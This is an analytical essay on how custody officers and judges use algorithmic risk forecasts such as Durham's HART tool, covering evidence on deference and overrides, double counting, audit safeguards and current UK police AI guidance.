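Distrust is one reason officials set risk scores aside. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how American criminal court judges' concern for their own legitimacy affects their use of pretrial scores. A score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can damage the standing of the judge who relies on it, so judges may be wary of relying on a tool even when others regard it as objective.

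Habit is another reason officials may set scores aside. An official who has set bail for twenty years has a settled view of what each kind of case deserves, and may return to it once attention to a reform fades. Officials may also have aims that the score does not measure, like the Virginia judges who were lenient with young defendants.

Officials may instead follow risk scores selectively. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing* also cites research in which practitioners were more likely to follow AI advice when it matched their own view. Urwin had predicted this of Durham's officers in 2016. An official who does this appears to follow the tool often, but it changes few of their decisions and makes them more confident in the rest. If their own view rests on a stereotype, a matching forecast will seem to confirm it.

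### Which explanations the studies can separate

Albright's study provides the clearest evidence because the recommendation changed while the prediction stayed the same. Better information cannot explain the judges' response, so protection from blame is a much more likely reason. Automation bias is harder to rule out, since some judges may have deferred to an official recommendation without thinking about blame.

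The Virginia study provides evidence that judges departed from the scores because they had other aims rather than because they generally distrusted the tool. Judges who distrusted it would have ignored the scores for defendants of all ages, but these judges responded to the scores and were systematically more lenient toward young defendants. The sex offender results fit the blame hypothesis, which Stevenson and Doleac offer as a possibility but could not test directly.

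Random assignment in Dane County showed that the assessment changed decisions, but not why. If one commissioner reread the file after seeing a high score and another simply copied the recommendation, the results would show both decisions moving towards the tool's recommendation, even though English law would treat the two officials very differently.

Stevenson's Kentucky results don't show whether judges lost faith in the scores or gradually returned to old routines, because either would produce the same decline. None of these studies deliberately varied how much time officials had, so the effect of time pressure remains largely unmeasured.

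Custody sergeants will probably defer to risk scores more than American judges do. Sergeants work for the organisation that chose the tool, and their superiors can question a decision the next morning. Many of the sergeants Dehaghani interviewed already avoided disagreements with investigators. Judges who set a score aside have no superior to question them in this way, although some must worry about re-election or reappointment.

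### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Laws and policies often respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that this requirement makes matters worse.

Oversight policies assume that people will notice a model's errors and biases and make exceptions where its rules are too rigid. Green reviews research on how people use algorithms, in government and elsewhere, and concludes that the "vast majority" of it shows they cannot do this reliably.

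Requiring human oversight makes a flawed tool look legitimate without correcting it. An agency that believes its staff will catch mistakes can feel justified in adopting the tool. When the tool causes harm, the managers who bought it and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to be in control.

VioGén fits Green's argument well. Officers could raise a risk level, which was meant to compensate for weaknesses in the questionnaire, but they rarely did. Durham's case for HART is open to the same criticism, because the developers relied on officers to make up for what the model lacked. Durham never reported whether officers corrected for those gaps after seeing a forecast.

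Green argues that people fail to correct algorithms reliably, not that they always obey them. American judges set many recommendations aside, and in Virginia they often had a respectable legal reason, but this answers only part of Green's argument. Judges in Kentucky also exercised plenty of discretion, but they used it less generously for Black defendants.

Using the Dane County data, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of their study, found that following the recommendation in every case would have produced worse decisions than the human ones, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a crime if released without it. On this evidence, keeping a person in charge protected defendants from an over-cautious tool. The result depends on how a county weighs unnecessary cash bail against new crimes. Imai and colleagues noted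 that the recommendations would look less severe to a county that gave enough weight to preventing new crimes.

Green's position largely holds against that reply too. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that human decisions were no more accurate with the assessment than without it. Their results are a good reason to keep a human decision-maker but no reason to introduce the tool and rely on that person to make it safe.

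The better defence of leaving custody decisions to officers is that most of what PACE requires them to consider lies outside the forecast, and without them nobody would consider it. This defence holds even if officers do not catch statistical errors. English law also limits the shift of responsibility that worries Green, because a suspect's claim would normally be against the chief constable.

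## Does local knowledge make an override better?

HART's developers wanted custody officers to keep the decision partly because officers would often have information that the model lacked. Some of this information, such as a long criminal record in another county, can show that a forecast is wrong. Other information, such as a suspect's duty to care for a parent, does not show that the forecast is wrong but gives the officer a legal reason to choose a different outcome. Researchers can test whether officials correct forecasts well by checking what people went on to do, but they cannot test in the same way whether an officer gave the right weight to a suspect's caring duties.

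### What the police knew about nine suspects

Urwin's thesis includes case studies of nine people arrested in 2013, comparing the information HART had with what the police could find in other systems. Urwin picked three of the cases by hand and drew the other six at random from particular types of correct and incorrect forecast.

The gap between Durham's data and national records is clearest for the man who received 454 low-risk votes and whom the police later arrested for rape, though they took no further action. He was a 32-year-old former soldier, in custody for a common assault linked to domestic abuse. He lived outside the force area and had no earlier record in Durham's data. National systems held six intelligence entries about him from two other forces, concerning domestic abuse and drugs, as well as a caution for criminal damage and a drink-driving conviction.

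An officer who had looked the suspect up would have had good reason to doubt the low forecast. But Urwin thought the missing records might have raised the forecast to moderate, and did not expect them to raise it to high. Even with better information than the model used, the officer might still have failed to foresee a serious offence.

In two other cases, the extra information supported the forecast. HART rated a 21-year-old man high risk without data on his conviction for affray in a neighbouring force area. This forecast counted as a very cautious error because Durham did not arrest him again within two years. But he received a caution for criminal damage after attending a police station voluntarily, and the neighbouring force fined him for being drunk and disorderly. HART also rated a 24-year-old man high risk, and Durham did not arrest him again. Police incident records, which HART did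 not use, described repeated domestic abuse, and Urwin thought it might be continuing.

In all three cases, the missing information made the man look more dangerous. This is to be expected, because police databases record arrests, incidents and warnings but seldom record that someone has found a job or stopped drinking. An officer who only searches more databases will therefore mostly find reasons to raise a forecast.

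Some of that information is also hard to interpret. Five of the nine people had warning markers on the Police National Computer for concerns such as violence, mental illness or suicide risk. HART's forecast was too low for two of these five, too high for one and correct for two. Nine cases are far too few to show whether such markers predict offending, but an officer could not have treated a marker as a simple sign that HART was wrong.

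### Facts that are hard to turn into data

Much local knowledge is not in any database. Oswald's examples include a suspect's work and family circumstances, social contacts, disability or mental health, and response to earlier help. The officer may also know about the victim or the community, or may have learned from experience to notice things that are hard to put into words. HART could count intelligence reports, but an officer who read them might find a link to organised crime that had never led to an arrest.

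Grove and Meehl, who defended statistical prediction, argued that if people sometimes beat a formula because they have more facts, researchers should add those facts to the formula. They also doubted that people learn much from their mistakes, because people seldom get useful feedback.

Oswald accepts that developers can add factors to a model, but argues that some of the meaning gets lost. For example, a database can record that a man lives with his brother, but it is much harder to record whether the brother gets him to work on time or commits burglaries with him. And however many factors the developers add, someone will eventually arrive at the custody desk with a relevant circumstance that the model does not cover.

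This is a good argument that officers will sometimes have useful information that a model lacks, but not that they will use it well.

### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl himself accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In a well-known example from 1954, a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema on a particular night, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula omits broken legs because they are too rare to affect its calculations, but anyone can see that the professor will stay at home.

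The broken-leg example works because the fact is easy to verify, almost settles the outcome, and needs no fine judgement about how to combine it with everything else. Meehl warned that people too often treat ordinary details as decisive exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones.

Facts as decisive as the broken leg in Meehl's example must be rare in a custody suite. One would be a severe stroke that has left a suspect unable to walk since his last burglary. Most items on Oswald's list are much weaker evidence. A new job or two weeks of drug treatment may make a man less likely to offend, but many men like him will offend anyway. Meehl's example therefore gives an officer little support for lowering a forecast because of a job offer, although the job may still be relevant to whether detention is necessary.

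### Why released and detained people cannot be compared directly

It is hard to test overrides by counting how often they turned out well, because researchers can see the results of only one kind. They can see whether someone offends after a judge releases that person against a tool's advice, but when a judge detains someone the tool would have released, nobody can find out what would have happened.

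Researchers cannot use released people with the same score to work out how often detained people would have offended if released. The judge may have detained people because they were drunk, threatening or homeless, so the two groups may have differed in ways the score does not show. If the judge was good at spotting danger, the detained people would have offended more often than the released people did.

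*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem in its study of bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States. The court's rota assigned cases roughly at random among people arrested at the same time, so strict and lenient judges received similar defendants.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low scores, and 14% of those released miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 90% of similar defendants, and the figure is 15%. If the trend continues, following the algorithm and releasing the whole group would bring the figure to about 16%.

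The researchers made this estimate at many cut-off scores. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, since a judge who releases fewer people will usually see fewer problems regardless of skill. They calculated that without the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

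The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

On average, the judges' overrides made decisions less accurate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

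The other 10% of judges, about six people, beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they probably did better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

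The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to some facts, such as an address in another state, and too little to others that were better predictors. After a defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they overreacted by detaining more low-risk people in unrelated cases, with no detectable improvement in results.

A police force could not simply identify the best 10% of its own custody officers and let only them override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges were accurate, but their figures for individual judges were too imprecise to identify most of the accurate ones reliably. A custody suite with high turnover would have even less data on each sergeant.

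These judges also had less local knowledge than a custody officer might. They usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and most hearings lasted under five minutes. A custody officer may deal with a suspect for hours and speak to the arresting officer, a nurse and a relative. The study is therefore strong evidence against casual overrides based on a file, but weaker evidence about what an officer can learn from a suspect in the cells.

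The law also gave the judges a narrower task than custody officers have. The judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so it was fair to judge their decisions by whether their predictions were right. A custody officer's override could look like a mistake in a study of reoffending and still be the right legal decision.

### Call workers who received the wrong scores

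A technical fault in Pennsylvania produced more encouraging evidence. In Allegheny County, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for each family's risk. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the worker could decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some inputs, often entering zero where there should have been a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports made before and after the tool was introduced. For the later reports, they could compare the score a worker saw with the one the worker should have seen.

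The call workers caught many of the mistakes. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. After an investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers had apparently noticed real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

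Workers were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families the system flagged for mandatory investigation, and still investigated 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. At lower scores, an overstated risk made little visible difference to their decisions.

The workers succeeded in large part because they could still see the correct records in the county's database and had learned to do the job before the tool arrived. They were often correcting a faulty input rather than outguessing a sound prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether workers trained with the tool from the start would have done as well.

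The former soldier in Durham was in a similar position to these families, because a sergeant could see the records HART lacked on the Police National Computer. The Allegheny study offers more support for an override in that situation than for one based on a hunch about a suspect whose records are complete.

### Raising a forecast and lowering one

Studies of clinicians suggest that overrides usually make risk tools less accurate. Kent and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent in which practitioners could adjust an offender's risk category. Raising the category worked better than lowering it, but overrides appeared to make predictions worse on every measure. Parent's *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (2022), about a similar tool for young offenders, cites that study and one from 2013 as evidence that overrides weaken prediction. Clinicians are supposed to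 override the tool only in exceptional cases.

The clinicians and Allegheny's call workers did different jobs, but both were better at correcting a risk rating that was too low than one that was too high. HART overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it, so officers would more often have needed to lower a forecast, the correction that people in these studies made less well.

### Judgement without a score to override

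British police have also had trouble predicting harm when they had no calculated score to correct. In *Dashing Hopes*, Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) studied the risk grades that officers in a large city force gave domestic abuse victims using the DASH checklist. In 41,570 cases of violence between current or former partners, they compared the grade with whether the victim suffered recorded serious harm within a year.

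Officers had given a high grade to only 5.7% of the victims who later suffered serious harm, and a standard grade, the lowest, to 67%. In pairs of one victim who was seriously harmed again and one who was not, the first had the higher risk grade about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a simple statistical model using the same 27 answers achieved about 60%.

Neither result is good, but the model did better even though an officer at the scene could have noticed things that the form did not ask about. Officers seem to have given most weight to how frightened the victim was and whether the abuse was getting worse. Answers about the abuser's criminal history, and about drugs, alcohol and mental health, were slightly better predictors, although no single answer was a strong one.

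Some of the high grades may have been right but looked wrong because the police then protected the victim. Turner and colleagues think this could explain only a little of the result, since officers gave fewer than 4% of victims a high grade. A bigger limitation for the question of overrides is that these officers were making their own assessment from a questionnaire, with no prediction to accept or correct.

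The wider research on tools and human judgement has the same limitation. A review by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two-thirds of the studies behind the older evidence for tools dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal decisions as a substitute for directly measuring anyone's judgement of risk.

Viljoen then led a 2025 review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, which Kent and colleagues cite. It covered 31 direct-comparison studies and 45,673 judgements of risk, and found that the tools' scores predicted violence, and offending in general, significantly better than people did without a tool. This is a good reason for an officer to start from a validated forecast instead of a first impression, but it does not settle what the officer should do after learning something that the tool could not have taken into account.

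### Should officers override a forecast at all?

The law professor Christopher Slobogin argues that officials should not adjust the result of a well-validated tool. As Kent and colleagues summarise the argument, people's intuitions about risk often rest on factors that the tool has already counted, so counting them again makes the result less accurate and defeats the purpose of using the tool.

The psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues take a different view, arguing that tools miss some facts about individuals and should therefore support professional judgement, not replace it. Fazel also co-wrote the 2026 article by Kent and colleagues, which takes a position between the two. Kent and colleagues would allow overrides only for "specific individual and contextual circumstances not captured by the tool", and would require the official to record the justification.

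Kent and colleagues give the example of someone a gang is targeting. The *Archer* case shows what this might look like at a police station, since no count of previous offences would have revealed the danger the sergeant saw. Kent and colleagues also point out that officials may be afraid to depart from a tool in serious cases, even when they have a reason as good as this.

The evidence on bail judges supports Slobogin's objection to overrides that merely reweigh familiar facts. But it is hard to see why an officer should follow a forecast based on an incomplete record, and the Allegheny workers showed that people can notice such gaps. Slobogin's argument also depends on the tool being well validated, and Durham never published a full evaluation of HART in live use.

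The middle position fits this evidence best, though it is harder to apply than it sounds. An officer may know a fact that the model does not include but that its predictors already partly reflect. For example, HART had no entry for heroin addiction, but an addict's repeated arrests for theft and drug possession would affect the forecast. The officer cannot tell how much they affected it, because the forecast combines hundreds of decision trees and gives no factor a fixed weight.

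Some tools give officials more help in using what they know. The Active Risk Management System for registered sex offenders, for example, makes the officer's ratings part of the assessment. HART gave custody officers a forecast with much less guidance on how to combine it with what they knew.

### Counting the same record twice

Suppose a custody officer in Durham is dealing with a man who has several convictions for violence, and HART forecasts that he is high risk. Those convictions are a large part of the reason for the forecast. If the officer then treats them as further evidence that the man is very dangerous, the officer is counting them twice.

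A rough calculation suggests that counting the man's convictions twice could nearly double his estimated risk. In the 2013 data, about 12% of all suspects went on to commit a serious offence, compared with about 34% of those with high forecasts. The odds are about 0.14 for the first group and 0.51 for the second, a 3.75-fold increase. Suppose the man's convictions account for the entire increase. If the officer starts from the 34% and multiplies the odds by 3.75 again because of the same convictions, the estimate becomes about 66% without any new information.

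Double counting can also lower a forecast. An officer might treat a suspect's clean record as a further reason for confidence, even though that record is largely why HART rated the suspect low risk.

Before changing a forecast, the officer therefore needs to ask whether a fact would still say something new about the suspect to a person who already knew everything in HART's data:

| What the officer knows | What HART already had | Could it justify an override? |
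|---|---|---|
| Ten arrests for theft in Durham | The number and type of offences | No, because it is already counted |
| Ten arrests for theft in another force area | Nothing | Yes, it could raise the forecast |
| Heroin addiction | Related arrests, but not the addiction | Perhaps, but part of its effect is already counted |
| 60 intelligence reports | The number, but not the content | Only if the content adds something specific |
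| A threat made in the police van tonight | Nothing | Yes, especially for a decision about the next few days |
| Sole care of a disabled parent | Nothing | It may not change the risk, but it can affect whether detention is proportionate |

In the last row, the officer does not dispute the forecast, so no study of predictive accuracy can show that the departure was wrong. Kent and colleagues similarly accept that police may consider matters other than risk, such as the effect of a bail decision on someone's job or education.

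### When local knowledge is only reputation

Officers sometimes describe a suspect as "well known to police". This may mean that they have seen him attack people, or only that colleagues have been stopping him for years. An officer who raises a forecast because of this description may be adding the force's past suspicion to a forecast that already reflects it.

One of Urwin's cases shows how hard it can be to separate the two. HART narrowly forecast a 27-year-old man as high risk, with 228 votes for high and 217 for moderate. Durham held 125 intelligence reports about him, and four forces had intelligence linking him to theft and burglary. The forecast counted as correct because the police later arrested him for robbery, although they took no further action over it. Urwin lists ten matters for which the police dealt with him after the forecast. Seven ended without further action, and only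 one led to a conviction.

The intelligence may have been right, since police often lack the evidence to charge someone who did commit a crime. But a reputation can also lead to arrests that seem to confirm it, because officers who believe a man is a burglar are more likely to suspect him when there is a burglary nearby.

Custody officers' own experience can mislead them in a similar way, because they see the people who return to the cells but seldom hear about those who stay out of trouble. After ten years, a sergeant may remember a dozen releases that went wrong and have no idea how many went well. Researchers also have missing results, but they can use the random assignment of cases to judges to correct for them, and the sergeant has no equivalent.

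Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The study had too few judges for this to be more than a hint that police experience makes people worse at predicting, but it is a reason not to assume that years of dealing with offenders will make someone's overrides accurate.

The same fact can also suggest different things to different officers. HART forecast low risk for a 17-year-old boy with no previous arrests, but the police knew that he often went missing. One officer might take this as a sign that he was out of control, and another might suspect that someone was exploiting him. The police later arrested him for alleged sexual offences against a child in his family but took no further action. His disappearances would not obviously have helped either officer foresee the arrest.

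Local knowledge is most useful when the officer can say what happened, when, and how anyone knows. "He told the arresting officer tonight that he would go back and hurt her" is specific, and someone can check it with the arresting officer. "He comes from a bad family" describes no event and would probably count against his brothers too, whatever they had done. The same standard applies to information in a suspect's favour. A promise to stop taking drugs is weak evidence, but a drug worker's confirmation that a man has kept every appointment for three months tells the officer something that neither HART nor his reputation would have.

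## What would keep the forecast advisory in practice?

An officer who knows something specific about a suspect needs a procedure that lets that knowledge change the decision. HART's developers proposed a checklist that covers most of the right subjects but lets each force judge its own answers. Six concrete safeguards would also help, though there is little evidence for some.

### ALGO-CARE

Oswald and colleagues drew up the ALGO-CARE checklist from their work on HART. Its letters stand for Advisory, Lawful, Granularity, Ownership, Challengeable, Accuracy, Responsible and Explainable, with a few questions under each. They wanted forces to be able to try unproven algorithms for a limited time and under controls. They also thought algorithms should have no influence on some decisions, such as those that could affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

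Under "Advisory", a force must say whether it uses the algorithm's assessment as advice, whether an officer keeps discretion, and what other human decision-making will add objectivity. Durham could have answered yes to the first two, and its developers said officers kept their discretion. Yet Checkpoint's protocol excluded anyone with a high forecast. A force can answer these questions sincerely from its policy documents without finding out what happens at the custody desk.

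"Challengeable" covers how the force will oversee and audit the tool once it is in use, for example to find bias. It also covers how the force notifies people, "as appropriate" to the tool's purpose, when an algorithm informs a criminal justice disposal. A force could meet the notification part by sending a letter after the decision, when the suspect can no longer influence it.

The checklist has no measure of how officers respond to a forecast. Under "Accuracy", a force has to justify the model's false positives and false negatives, but not the errors officers make after seeing its output. The checklist also sets no level of agreement between officers and the model at which a force should start to worry.

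### Recording a view first

If an officer sees the forecast before forming a view, nobody can later establish what the officer would have thought without it. Writing the view down first creates a record of the officer's own judgment. It may also make the officer study the case before the forecast affects what they look for.

Each time Durham ran the first version of HART, officers had to make their own prediction too, according to Oswald and colleagues, but they predicted only new arrests. A sergeant deciding on bail would do better to record a provisional decision, such as release with a curfew, and the main reason for it. The system should lock that entry before it displays the forecast.

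Recording their own view takes officers a minute or two, but they may resent it, and about a fifth of the required forecasts were missing from Durham's 2016 study. An officer who wants to avoid questions could also enter "moderate" every time. Some officers may refuse to change a recorded view because doing so looks like admitting a mistake, and they would then ignore good advice as well as bad.

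Durham published no evidence on whether having officers record their own view before seeing the forecast changed any decisions. The record would still be worth having, because auditors would need it to check how far officers defer to the forecast.

### What the screen shows

A label such as "high risk" doesn't show how close the case was to the cut-off or how often the label is wrong. Kent and colleagues suggest showing the probability of an outcome over a stated period. An officer could then treat a suspect at 29% much like one at 30%, even if a cut-off fell between them. But probabilities are harder for frontline officers to interpret. Kent and colleagues warn that officers without training may turn them back into labels, for instance by assuming that anything above 70% is high risk.

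Displaying HART's votes would not have met this standard, because the votes were not probabilities. Durham would have had to group past suspects with similar votes and count how many had each outcome. A simpler screen could have used the 2013 results, in which about 34 of every 100 people with a high forecast had a serious offence recorded within two years, 54 had only less serious offences and 12 had none.

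The screen should also list what the model did not have. For HART, it could have read, "Durham records only. 60 intelligence reports counted, contents not used." The sergeant would then know to check the Police National Computer and the reports themselves. The best evidence for this part of the safeguard comes from Allegheny County, where call workers caught many wrong scores largely because they could still see the correct records.

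The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) suggests a disclaimer that AI-generated answers may not be fully reliable, complete or unbiased. A sergeant can easily stop reading a warning that is the same on every screen, and it does not identify which record to check. The College also expects officers to know what data an output comes from, which is more useful.

Better screens cost money to maintain because their figures have to be kept current, and a precise but outdated percentage can mislead more than a vague label. HART had become less accurate by 2016–17, so figures from 2013 would probably have been out of date by the time sergeants saw them.

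### Reasons for agreeing as well as overriding

Kent and colleagues want officers to document and justify every override. This discourages overrides made on a whim, but if only overrides need a written reason, agreeing with the forecast is quicker. At 3am, with a queue at the desk, the time saved could matter more than anything in the training. Asking for a written reason whether officers agree or override removes the incentive to agree just to save time.

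Written reasons do not guarantee independent thought, because people can easily write an acceptable reason for a decision they have already made. PACE already requires custody officers to record the grounds for detention, yet Dehaghani saw no officer refuse to detain a suspect at the desk.

The wording of the question may help. An officer asked "Why do you agree?" can answer by repeating the suspect's record, but a two-year forecast does not contain the answer to "What could happen before the first court hearing, and why would bail conditions not prevent it?" A supervisor should also read a sample of the answers, since officers will soon notice if nobody does.

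The form has to be short. Kent and colleagues report that some officers using the Active Risk Management System struggled to complete it to the required standard because of their caseloads. Probation staff called OASys, their lengthy risk assessment, "the worst tax form you've ever seen", and some disengaged from it. A force can probably expect at most one or two sentences per custody decision.

### Telling the suspect

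The suspect may be the only person in the building who knows that a record is wrong or out of date. Lander's *Police machine learning may have ‘unintended consequences that are difficult to anticipate’* (2018) reported that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, recommended that national guidance cover how forces present predictions to the people concerned. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* goes further, calling for a right to be told about any AI-assisted decision and given enough information to challenge it.

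Before the decision, it would be more useful for the custody officer to put the main facts to the suspect than to tell him that a computer rates him high risk, which would probably start an argument about the label. The officer could say, "Our system has you at this address, with three arrests last year. Is any of that wrong, and has anything changed?"

The conversation takes a few minutes, or longer if the suspect first wants a solicitor's advice, which he may well want because the prosecution could use what he says. The officer may also have to withhold intelligence. Kent and colleagues are also concerned that people who know which factors lead to a high rating could conceal or manipulate them. This is a weak objection to disclosing HART's predictors, because most of them were past offences, which a suspect could not change.

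This safeguard has some legal support. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, describes an Austrian case in which the court considered what stopped decisions from being solely automated. The controls it relied on included discussing the outcome with the person, training advisers to make independent assessments, keeping records and offering an independent review. The case is not binding in England, and it did not address whether people made better decisions as a result.

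### Reviewing decisions by what the officer knew

Suppose sergeants release 100 people with high forecasts, and every release is sensible on the facts. Based on the 2013 figures, about 34 of those people would still have a serious offence recorded within two years. If a manager reviewed only those 34 cases, it would look as if an officer had ignored a warning in each one, and the review would miss any unnecessary detentions.

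The College of Policing's risk principles already require reviewers to ask whether a decision was reasonable in the circumstances at the time. To make that credible to custody officers, a force could state in writing that departing from a forecast for recorded reasons is not misconduct in itself. It could also review a random sample of decisions, including detentions and releases that went well, so that a review does not imply that something went wrong.

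A written policy might protect a sergeant from blame for a well-reasoned release, as lenient recommendations did for the Kentucky judges Albright studied, but this evidence is indirect. The policy could not stop a coroner or a newspaper from blaming the sergeant. Its hardest test would come if a released suspect killed someone and the chief constable had to defend the sergeant in public.

### No rule that makes the forecast a gate

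None of these safeguards helps a suspect whom a rule has already excluded. Instead of a rule like Checkpoint's, a force could let sergeants refer any suspect if they state their reasons. Researchers can analyse these exceptions separately and keep the main comparison intact, which addresses Durham's worry that exceptions would spoil its randomised trial. Durham could also have randomised everyone who met the other nine conditions and used the forecast only when analysing the results. This would also have shown whether Checkpoint worked for people with high and low forecasts, which a trial limited to moderate forecasts could not.

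If the force had opened the programme by dropping the moderate-risk rule, it would have needed more navigators or another way to ration places, because Routledge expected the rule to remove about half of the offenders each month. The force would also have accepted some risk that participants would commit serious crimes, though almost 10% of people with a moderate forecast in 2013 went on to do so anyway.

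If places are scarce, a force can still treat the forecast as one of several reasons for offering them. It should then count how often sergeants depart from the forecast, because if they never do, the forecast still decides in practice who is offered a place.

### A constructed audit of 1,000 cases

In an invented example, officers record their own risk category in 1,000 cases before seeing the forecast. Their category matches the forecast in 560 cases, close to the 56% agreement in Durham's blind study, and differs in 440. After seeing the forecast, they agree with it in 900 cases. None of the initial matches has changed, so officers have switched to the forecast category in 340 of the 440 disagreements, or 77%.

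A force that recorded only final views would see 100 overrides in 1,000 cases. It might conclude that its officers were exercising judgement and that the model was usually persuasive. But a very different force, B, could produce the same figure:

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| First view matched the forecast | 560 | 880 |
| First view differed | 440 | 120 |
| Switched to the forecast | 340 | 20 |
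| Kept their own view | 100 | 100 |
| Final agreement | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Disagreements that ended in a switch | 77% | 17% |

In force B, the model's forecasts mostly matched what officers already thought, and officers usually kept their own assessment when they did not. In force A, seeing the forecast changed a third of all the officers' assessments. Kent and colleagues recommend that oversight bodies track how often officers override a tool and in which direction. This is worth doing, but it would not distinguish these two forces unless the bodies also had the officers' assessments from before they saw the forecast.

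The 77% does not prove that force A's officers deferred too much. Some of them may have looked at the file again, found something they had missed and changed their minds for a good reason. Outcomes would help to separate the two explanations. Suppose that after two years the forecast proves right in 180 of the 440 disagreements, the officer's first view in 160 and neither in 100. Two groups of officers could each have switched 340 times:

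| Which view proved right | Cases | Switches by officers who defer | Switches by officers who learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 180 | 139 | 170 |
| Officer's first view | 160 | 124 | 90 |
| Neither | 100 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 440 | 340 | 340 |

The deferring officers switch at the same rate whether the model is right or wrong. They correct 139 of their own mistakes but abandon 124 correct views, a net gain of 15. The learning officers switch more selectively, for a net gain of 80. Overall, both groups switch equally often and end up agreeing with the model equally often.

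Outcomes take two years to collect, and they can mislead if the police detained or helped some of the people in the meantime. A force can see at once whether officers switch to the forecast more often when it is higher than their own than when it is lower. In Durham's blind study, the forecast was higher than the officer's in 61% of disagreements, which would be about 270 of the 440 here. If officers switched in 250 of those 270 cases but in only 90 of the 170 where the forecast was lower, fear of blame would be a plausible explanation, but officers might also have good reason to distrust low forecasts from a model with no national records.

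An auditor could also check what officers did between the two entries. A sergeant who opened the intelligence file and cited a report from it probably learned something, while one who changed the entry after four seconds probably did not. In training, the force could give officers old cases with deliberately wrong forecasts and see who noticed. It could also withhold the forecast in randomly selected live cases, as Durham once planned, and compare decisions made with and without it.

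Officers' first views also need monitoring over time. If initial agreement rose from 560 to 800 in a year, officers might have become better at judging risk, or they might have learned to guess the computer's forecast. A blind comparison of their first views with later outcomes could distinguish the two.

A sergeant can accept a forecast of high risk and still release the suspect because a curfew would be enough, so the audit should record the decision separately from the risk category.

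### What current police guidance requires

In England and Wales, the main guidance comes from the College of Policing, which published a set of documents on AI and data-driven technology in June 2025. Under its *Data ethics principles*, it is "essential that a human makes the final decision" where a technology's output could affect people. Developers and users must also give "due regard" to the principles in the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing*, which every member of the council endorsed in September 2023.

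More detailed expectations are spread across several documents:

- **Policy.** The College of Policing's *Introduction* (2025) calls for clear limits on how, when and where a force uses a tool and, where appropriate, details of the role that makes the human decision.
- **Training.** Under the College of Policing's *Evolve* (2025), that person should learn about the tool's limitations and how it arrives at a recommendation. Forces should also consider how the tool presents its outputs.
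- **Testing.** The College of Policing's *Embed* sets the standard that a tool should work better than existing approaches or provide a new capability. It also provides for a complaints process open to the public and a senior person able to halt deployment.
- **Monitoring.** Forces should set thresholds that trigger human review and retesting, and specify the level of human oversight for each tool.

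HART would have struggled to meet the testing standard in 2017, because Durham had no results comparing the model's accuracy with its officers'. But the College allows operational trials before full deployment, so a limited experiment could still have gone ahead.

The guidance is much less specific about deference. RUSI had recommended a clear process for cases where an officer and an algorithm disagree, and research on how such tools change officers' behaviour. *Ongoing monitoring* instead leaves officers to judge professionally when to follow or depart from AI. Neither it nor *Evolve* includes a step in which officers record their own view first. The College of Policing's *Data-driven technologies* (2025) explicitly does not specify which performance metrics a force should gather for each type of technology, so a force could follow it without counting switches or overrides.

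Outside scrutiny is mostly advisory too. The College of Policing's *Governance* (2025) "strongly encouraged" independent ethics committees for high-risk uses, with an independent chair and members from academia and the local community. The office of the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, should convene them. The force should document a committee's advice and its effect, but the chief constable makes the decision. The government plans to abolish and replace police and crime commissioners, so another body may soon have to convene these committees.

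A new national centre, PoliceAI, opened in June 2026. According to the UK Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), it will test models and run a public registry of the tools forces use, including the tools' risks and how forces reduce them. The government expects every chief constable to complete the registry. Chief officers, not PoliceAI, will still judge whether using a tool is ethical. A registry entry could disclose that a custody forecast exists, but the public would also need the switching and override figures to judge whether it was advisory in practice.

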